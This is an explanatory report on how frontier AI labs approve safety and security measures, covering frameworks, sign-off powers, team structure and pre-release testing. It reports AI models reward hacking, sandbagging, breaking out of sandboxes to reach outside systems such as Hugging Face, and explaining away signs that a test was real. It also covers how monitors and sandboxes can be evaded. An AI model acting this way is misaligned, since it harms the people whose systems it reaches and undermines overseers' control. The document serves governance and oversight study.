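# Who approves safety and security measures at frontier AI labs before a model is tested or released

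## The stages a model passes and the people who approve them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies build such models, and for the most part they decide for themselves when to train a new model further, test it, let their own staff use it and release it. Since 2023 the largest of them have published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they make these decisions when the stakes are highest. Each framework sets out which severe harms the company is guarding against and the level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A framework also states who in the company judges whether the safeguards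 are good enough.

Six developers have published frameworks that allow some comparison: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most. Nearly everything outsiders know about the process comes from the companies' own documents, which are good evidence of the rules but much weaker evidence that anyone followed them. Companies occasionally report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic itself judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

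### From training to release

Suppose that one of these companies sets out to build a model called Heron.

Over weeks or months of training, the company's computers adjust Heron's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to drop whatever restraint the company built in. Theft by a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee is therefore a danger from early on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document about its legal duties, lists the usual defences: the company encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs what people with access do. Under Anthropic's more detailed plans of 2024, an employee would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the weights, and the company would plant fake weights to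 catch intruders.

Later in training, Heron goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and earns a reward for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* explains that models at this stage often finish tasks in risky, unintended ways that earn more reward, which is called reward hacking. This is one reason the company keeps Heron in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But if Heron is good at breaking into computers, it may exploit a gap in the sandbox to earn more reward.

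Testers next try to find the most that Heron could do for a determined attacker. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore tests with the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a variant of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. This version can be more dangerous than the one customers will use, so the main concern is that it could escape the test environment. An unreleased OpenAI model did so in July 2026, when it reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links this incident to the company's later tightening of controls on its research systems.

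Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. A model may perform worse under evaluation than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may not have found the best way to prompt it. OpenAI treats any single round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Once the company is satisfied enough with the tests, its own staff start to use Heron, a stage called internal deployment. The risks of this stage are easy to underrate because no customer is involved and nothing has been announced. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The main worry here is that the model itself might cause harm, by getting round security restrictions or sending sensitive data somewhere it should not go. Pre-deployment tests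 can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff a model built for long-running tasks. They saw failures that none of the existing evaluations had captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and added monitoring.

External deployment gives customers access to Heron, and some of them will try to misuse it, for instance to automate break-ins or to get help with a biological weapon. OpenAI groups the possible defences by the claim they support. The company may argue that malicious users cannot extract the dangerous ability, because Heron refuses and withstands attempts to trick it; that monitors will catch such users before they do unacceptable damage; or that only trustworthy people have access. The company can still withdraw Heron if it runs only on the company's own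 servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

The order is looser than this suggests. Companies test saved copies of a model while training continues, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes a single research stage followed by internal and external deployment. Dangers also carry over from one stage to the next, since a thief can take the weights after release as well as before it.

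OpenAI has two capability thresholds, and how early the safeguards must be in place depends on which one Heron crosses. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk. It needs suitable security while the company develops it and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level creates a qualitatively new threat, and needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. The details vary with the kind of danger. If Heron reaches High in cybersecurity, the company must have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If it reaches High in biology and chemistry, the corresponding guideline covers security and misuse by outsiders, and the misuse safeguards are required only before external deployment.

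### The people and their papers

The chief information security officer (CISO) protects the company's systems, networks and model weights. The head of safety leads the staff who measure what Heron can do and build safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. Titles differ between companies. OpenAI has a Head of Safety Systems, whose organisation includes a head of preparedness. According to a job listing covered by SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness develops threat models, runs capability evaluations, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. The CISO is much less prominent in OpenAI's published rules. The title does not appear in the Preparedness Framework and appears only once in the Frontier Governance Framework, in a list of people who may propose changes to that document.

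An internal review group usually sits above these executives, reads the evidence and forms a view. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The chief executive is above this group, and the board is above the chief executive. The board may give the subject to a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's arrangement is different. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's frontier safety framework, committed it to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with no financial stake, elects directors and has some oversight powers.

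These people mostly judge Heron from documents.

| Document | Contents | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities Report (OpenAI) | Results of the automated tests, with notes on how far to trust them | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguards Report (OpenAI) | The ways Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, evidence that it works, and the residual risk, meaning the risk still left | The Safety Advisory Group |
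| System card | An account of the tests and safeguards, published at launch | The public |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | A periodic assessment of severe risks across the company's models | The public, and sometimes external reviewers |

Unlike the others, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is not tied to one launch. It has sections on weight security, sandboxing and the review before internal deployment, and one in which Claude, Anthropic's model, reviews the assessment.

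A safety case is a more demanding document. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

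### To advise, to approve, to veto, to review

An outsider who hears that a committee is "involved" in a decision about Heron can't tell which of four powers it holds. The difference between them matters only when people disagree.

An adviser gives an opinion, which the person in charge can disregard. An approver must agree on the record before a step can go ahead, which is a sign-off in the strict sense. With a veto, the step goes ahead unless the holder objects. If nobody responds, Heron stops where approval is required but proceeds where someone only holds a veto. A veto is therefore only as useful as its holder's knowledge and time allow. A reviewer examines a decision after someone else has made it and may be able to undo it. Review helps when harm builds up slowly, but hardly at all if someone has already stolen the weights.

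Now suppose Heron's maker follows OpenAI's rules. The staff finish testing, and the Safety Advisory Group concludes from the Capabilities Report that Heron has reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. The group finds from the Safeguards Report that the defences against misuse are too weak, so it recommends that the company hold back the general release and offer Heron to a small set of vetted customers. The chief executive thinks the group is too cautious and orders the general release for Wednesday.

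This decision follows the Preparedness Framework's rules on who decides. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it, but the framework doesn't require Heron's release to wait for either of them. If the directors hear about the disagreement on Friday, they can only review a release that has already happened. MediaNama, covering the first version of the framework in 2023, described the board as having a veto. The 2025 version says the board "may reverse a decision", which works as a veto only if the directors hear about the decision before the release.

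One person decided whether to approve Heron, with input from a group of advisers. The board could stop the release if it acted early enough, and a committee can look into it afterwards. The advisers owe their positions to the approver's side, since OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and picks their chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

The arrangement has advantages. It makes clear who is responsible, and it lets a company act fast when a safeguard fails. It also limits the chief executive, because the same framework bars the release of a High model unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An executive who overrules the advisers has to maintain that this condition is met, though the executive also judges whether it is. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, which would leave a record of the disagreement. Employees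 may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

Earlier in the process, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That decision matters because a model outside the framework never needs a Safeguards Report.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. That power does not by itself give the Trust a say over whether Heron is released.

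### Where the written rules came from

OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a test version of its own framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023. Anthropic claims some credit for the spread of the idea, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

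Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (PF), staff would rate a model's risk after safeguards on a four-level scale. The company could release the model only if it scored "medium" or below, and develop it further only at "high" or below. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and replaced the score with a decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI dropped the score because it had come to regard repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed way to measure safeguards, but the decision now depends more on someone's judgement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

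At a government-led summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all six discussed here, signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for severe risks. The companies also borrowed from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its own Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's.

From 2025 some of this became law, chiefly through the European Union's AI Act and a Californian statute on frontier AI. In response, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The legal threshold for a serious risk is a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, which is far lower than the company's own threshold. But for deployment decisions, the company still refers readers to the appendix of its Preparedness Framework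 that gives the chief executive the final say.

The companies keep rewriting these rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. In August 2026 it was still preparing the next version, eWeek reported. On 1 September, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

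## How security and safety teams divide the work

A model that can hack as well as Astra concerns both the security team and the safety team. Corporate security was an established field long before language models existed, while the methods for testing models for dangerous abilities have been in development for only a few years. The division of work affects sign-off because the team responsible for a protection usually also supplies the evidence that it works.

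### Who owns which protection

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a complete list of who owns each measure, though Anthropic comes closer. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of goals with deadlines, separates three kinds of work. Security prevents theft, sabotage or manipulation of the models. Safeguards prevents dangerous use, by customers or inside the company. Alignment keeps the models from causing harm on their own. Safeguards and Alignment are both safety work in the usual sense. On the security side, a Databricks speaker biography of Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first CISO, mentions detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT.

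The usual division, pieced together from the two companies' documents, looks roughly like this:

| Protection | Main owner | Where the other team comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Security | Safety's capability tests determine how strong the protection must be |
| Staff access | Security | Safety staff need versions of the model that rarely refuse, so they are among the insiders to watch |
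| Sandboxes | Shared | Security hardens the isolation, and safety staff run their tests inside it |
| Monitoring of model behaviour | Shared | Safety staff define suspicious conduct, and security staff look for signs of intrusion in the same logs |
| Misuse filters | Safety | Internal tools and accounts can give staff or contractors a route around the filters |
| Capability tests | Safety | Security has to keep the tested model contained |

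Even misuse filters, which look like the clearest case of safety work, need someone to make sure that all traffic passes through them. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

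Sandboxes are harder to assign to one team. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists them among the safeguards against a misaligned model, alongside limits on internet access and credentials. Its Frontier Governance Framework puts sandboxed execution under security, in an entry about insider threats. The same sandbox has to stop both a dishonest employee and the model. OpenAI also keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and a model's escape from its sandbox could plausibly fall under either.

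### When the model is the intruder

The teams used to divide their work on the assumption that attackers were people and that the model was something they might steal. In 2025, OpenAI's framework already warned that a model with High cyber capability, if able to work autonomously for long periods, might get past sandboxing or monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Tests for biology and self-improvement run in a sandbox under monitoring, so their results are also in doubt if the model can tamper with either.

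The security team also depends on the safety team. How strong a sandbox must be depends on how well the model can hack, which the safety team learns only by testing the model inside a sandbox. OpenAI suggests a partial solution it calls canary evaluations, in which testers have the model attack simpler, easier-to-exploit versions of the company's security controls. If the model can't defeat the weaker controls, the real ones probably have some margin, and if it can, the company has a warning before the real ones fail. This works only if the model tries its best and the weaker controls resemble the real ones closely enough.

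In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases of its own and on 30 July reported three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The first fault was motivated reasoning. The evaluators had told the models that the environment was simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence that it was real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve the exercise.

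Anthropic also maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the failure, because the environment belonged to someone else. Both statements can be true, in which case the failure occurred in an area that neither team was watching closely. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

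Anthropic's new rules for evaluators combine safety and security work. Prompts must state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the test that may turn out to be false. Someone must verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. The model that the safety team is testing should also try to escape before the runs begin, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, to help the security team find holes. Anthropic now counts three dangers to its systems: theft, its own models hacking their way out, and attackers using its models or other companies' models to get in.

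### What the written standards require

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI requires the security practices in Appendix C.3 of the Preparedness Framework. Most of them would be familiar to security staff at a bank. OpenAI commits to identifying who might attack and how, and to layering its defences so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. It follows "zero trust", which means it does not trust a user or machine merely because it is already inside the network. Staff receive only the access their job requires, and they log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices. More than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure. On-call staff monitor the logs around the clock, and red teams look for weaknesses by acting as attackers.

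Third-party auditors regularly validate these controls, and OpenAI's leadership receives reports of the assessments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, both common across the software industry. Such audits check that a company has suitable controls and keeps operating them, but they don't establish whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Astra's weights. C.3 also doesn't require any named officer, including the CISO, to sign a statement that a particular model's protection meets the High standard. The nearest equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group's verdict on the Safeguards Report, which covers both security controls and misuse safeguards.

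C.3 lists controls only up to the High level. The 2025 framework lists none for a Critical model and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some.

Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to its current models. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, but describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Its non-binding plans from October 2024 are more specific. They include allowing only approved software to run on staff machines, giving employees different clearance levels for sensitive research, and sweeping offices for listening devices. An Executive Risk Council would oversee and periodically review the security programmes. No public document confirms item by item that Anthropic carried out these plans.

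On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who turns against the company. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards the same month. In its roadmap, the company aims for strong protection against "most attackers" who try to steal model weights, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic judges its own compliance and publishes updates in its Risk Reports, which outside reviewers sometimes examine.

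*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably keep away from a model's weights.

| RAND level | Attacker the system should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
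| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A list of controls is easy to audit, but it doesn't show which attackers the controls would stop. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop, but judging whether a given company could do so is difficult. RAND published the levels as a benchmark and does not certify companies against them, so a company that claims a level is relying on its own assessment unless it hires someone to check. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, so it omits part of what RAND expects at SL3.

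Anthropic uses the scale in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks security roughly at SL4 would be appropriate once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and again once models can automate the work of top research teams. Its own commitment at the biological threshold is weaker than what it recommends. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. It says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, because a company that held back while others went ahead might leave the world less safe.

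One recommendation for automated research is that developers should restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with a model. The people the security team guards against would then include the person who makes the final decision on a release.

Anthropic's progress shows that the stronger measures take a long time to put in place. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on ordinary hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to learn how much they would slow people down, and had put off the matching physical security. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of the ordinary hardening improvements on its list by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, the company considers it plausible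 that its models could automate top-tier research as soon as early 2027.

### Who leads the two sides

Vitaly Gudanets, formerly head of cybersecurity at Netflix, is Anthropic's CISO. Clinton stayed on as his deputy, The Stack reported. When Anthropic announced Rahul Patil as chief technology officer in October 2025, it placed security within his engineering organisation, alongside product, compute and infrastructure. This suggests that the CISO answers to an executive who is also responsible for shipping products, although Anthropic didn't state the reporting line in the announcement. On the safety side, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

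OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir, a data analysis company, as its CISO in October 2024. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks states who the CISO reports to. Leadership on the safety side has changed repeatedly. In February 2026 OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company moved safety back into research in July, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left then. By August Scandinaro had moved, after about five months in the preparedness job, to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI then named Saachi Jain head of safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams.

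OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 names the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. By mid-August, the people in both roles had left them.

The CISO is on the same list, and proposing changes is the only power the two frameworks give the post by name. OpenAI's legal department oversees the update process and decides which changes are necessary, so the CISO cannot block an amendment. Neither framework lets the CISO veto training, testing, internal use or release. The leadership could appoint the CISO to the Safety Advisory Group, but that group only advises.

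Anthropic's 2024 plans come closer to a security veto. Anthropic intended the security team to review infrastructure changes and another employee to approve access to the weights. A reviewer could hold up an engineer by withholding approval, but this power covers only servers and access rights, not the decision to release a model. In practice, a CISO may have more influence than the published rules suggest, because a chief executive who overrode a written warning about weight theft would be taking a considerable personal risk.

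### One team or several

People in finance have long argued for keeping the teams that check separate from the teams that build. Someone who built a safeguard and has a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains, divides responsibility accordingly. Operating staff manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists set standards and challenge the operating staff. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so that managers cannot filter what directors hear.

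Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Among other benefits, he expected it to expose risks that every team assumes another team is handling. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He considered an internal audit function an obvious step, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

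The AI companies fit the scheme poorly. Security and safety staff are supposed to challenge the researchers, but they also build many of the safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and, according to TNW, designed measures to contain them, so it was partly judging its own work even before the summer of 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions internal security audits, but neither of the company's frameworks describes an independent internal audit function that reports to the board. The closest substitutes are internal and outside security audits, which don't cover the safety team's work, and reviews by legal and compliance staff.

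The argument for joint teams is that people who work on a model every day know where it misbehaves and can fix a fault without first explaining it to another department. TNW also objects that a central risk team may end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. Separate teams also need a way to settle disagreements, because an independent check doesn't help much when someone can dismiss its findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

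OpenAI's reorganisation is the obvious test of these arguments, but OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and distributed its work among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point. TNW notes that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, so the disagreement is largely over whether the result still counts as a team.

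For sign-off, who can see all the evidence and refuse approval matters more than the name. TNW objected that no single team had a complete view anymore. According to OpenAI, Jain does. That is a reasonable but partial answer, because it relies on one executive to bring all three subjects together, in a post whose previous holder had just left. The specialists also work closer to the teams whose models they assess. If they became reluctant to report bad news, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

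OpenAI slowed its next model in early August because of the model's cyber abilities, after the change had reportedly taken place. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the company could still restrain itself without the old structure. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the decision, and the attack on Hugging Face had given everyone in the company a strong reason for caution. A case in which only the specialists saw the danger would be a better test.

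OpenAI has disbanded several such groups. TNW lists two before Preparedness: the superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future systems, and the AGI readiness team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* adds a seven-person group that promoted the company's mission. Few of these teams lasted long enough to gain the standing that a challenger needs. Their purposes differed, however, so the list doesn't prove that OpenAI was removing checks.

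Anthropic's experience in the same year gives more support to joint work. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says it did this because its Mythos model had become worth stealing for well-resourced attackers, and because its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the older access controls couldn't handle. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features.

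Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. A separate review department could have listed these weaknesses but would have struggled to fix them in a few months. The security team could fix them because the company put the team's priorities ahead of product launches. No published rule gives the CISO the authority to require this.

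The same effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Hundreds of people spent the spring securing Anthropic's own systems while Claude was running without its cyber safeguards in environments the company did not control. Schuett wanted the three lines to expose this sort of gap. An internal auditor with a list of every place where the company's models ran might have asked who checked each sandbox, but only if the list included evaluators' servers, which Anthropic's own specialists evidently had not counted.

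## Approval before a model is trained, tested or used inside the company

The evaluators' servers that Anthropic overlooked in the spring were test environments, where companies run their models with the fewest restraints. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers. Testers turn off both safeguards to see what the model could do for someone who got past them.

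The July test in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems was of this kind. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards.

"Safeguards" covers different kinds of measures. Refusals and classifiers limit what a model will do for the person using it, and testers have good reason to switch them off. Monitoring and sandboxes limit the damage when a model does something nobody asked for, and removing them rarely makes a test more accurate. Internet access is a harder case because some training tasks involve web searches, which need either the internet or a convincing copy of it.

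OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. So before the model's capabilities were tested, someone had decided, or everyone had assumed, that it was too weak to need monitoring.

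METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests just before release come too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it. An agent inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR points out that governments require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys a product. It also objects that a company working in secret exposes the public to a risk without their knowledge or consent.

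In November 2026, OpenAI gave three reasons for controlling research more tightly than release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese. First, researchers handle models that have not yet had the safety training and review required for release. Second, they sometimes run much larger set-ups than a customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, a model in training takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

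### Who approves the set-up of a test

Before a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities, someone has to agree that the model's refusals can be disabled, that the sandbox is strong enough for that model, and that any connection to the outside is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group to approve threat models and judge results, but it doesn't assign anyone to approve the test set-up.

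OpenAI surely has internal procedures for this, and an engineer would presumably need permission to open a sandbox to the internet, but outsiders can't tell who grants it. The company's other publications are no more specific. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how far AI now speeds up the company's own research, says that people rather than AI still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but it doesn't specify which people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how staff track signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and use them when deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't identify who makes that decision.

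This matters more because the choices were not routine. A named approver in July would have had to state on record that the model was too weak to need monitoring. People tend to check a claim more carefully when they have to sign it, and others could have questioned the approver afterwards.

MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quotes a promise from the first version of OpenAI's framework to add extra security measures for models with high or critical risk before mitigation. Under this principle, a model's risk without safeguards should determine how securely the company protects it. That is the right measure for tests run with the safeguards removed.

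### What OpenAI's framework covers before release

The Preparedness Framework applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that only staff will use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. A High or Critical rating determines when safeguards are due, but only for these systems.

The July model shows how a system can go without a separate review. 日本時事新聞 reports that it was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release, on roughly the same scale as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff could easily have concluded that it was not a substantial increase over the models they already had, and the framework would then not have required a separate review, whatever the model went on to do with its safeguards off.

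OpenAI also sets thresholds for only three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group of "Research Categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. These are among the abilities that matter most before release, because the people most exposed to a model that works alone for days and gets round its restraints are then the ones running it. A danger must meet five criteria to qualify for a threshold, including that OpenAI can measure it. That is reasonable for a rule that depends on measurements, but it means the rule can leave out a danger because it is hard to test for.

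Checks also have to keep up with models that change every few weeks. To do this, OpenAI runs automated tests on frequent updates and adds in-depth reviews by people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The automated tests can flag a model that has become much better at a known task, but they are less likely to catch new behavior that nobody has written a test for.

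### August 2026: halted workloads and new requirements

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, which its tests suggested might be Critical in cybersecurity, and on 18 August it published the conditions for resuming. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company had halted certain frontier workloads (jobs on its research computers) that could run code or reach the internet. It had since introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. Astra's workloads would stay paused until engineers had moved them fully to the new set-up.

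OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and from 7 August it applied the same monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing a run needs, according to Constantin. The team that pays for the computing therefore always has a reason to leave a run unmonitored when the model seems harmless, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to that team.

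The Sol rule is probably the most useful of the August changes. It applies according to how capable a model is, regardless of OpenAI's release plans. It should cover a repeat of the July test with the same model.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff hardened the research environments and attacked them to look for vulnerabilities. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI would start that run only after using smaller runs to "validate our safeguards" and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend). The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

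It is easier to check whether an engineer has moved a workload into the new environment than whether there is enough evidence of alignment, which is a matter of opinion. OpenAI set the alignment condition itself and decided ten days later that it had met it. The company may well have been right, and it did stop work on Astra while the model's classification was still uncertain, which was more cautious than waiting for a formal finding.

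### September 2026: safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before developers continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. This is more orderly than an emergency pause. Applying the requirement during a run is sensible because a model can gain dangerous abilities halfway through a run that looked safe at the start.

Ideally, this documentation is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to the context in which a developer deploys the system. An argument that a model is safe in a sealed sandbox does little to show that the same model is safe with access to the company's code. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should make such an argument for training and fine-tuning as well as deployment, and it counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment. On that definition,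 a company deploys a model as soon as its own engineers start using it in their work.

OpenAI's guidelines, which The Indian Express describes, cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Put together as a safety case, they would support an argument along these lines:

- Training does not teach the model to cheat. Staff and AI agents clean the training tasks of exploitable faults, and the automated graders penalise attempts to hack the environment.
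- A model that tries to get out anyway will fail. Staff attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could touch, and close the gaps they find.
- If it does get out, someone will know. A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run. Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can edit.

Some of the guidelines protect the evidence. OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and to set thresholds that block the run if this happens too often. It also wants to keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders. If graders could penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

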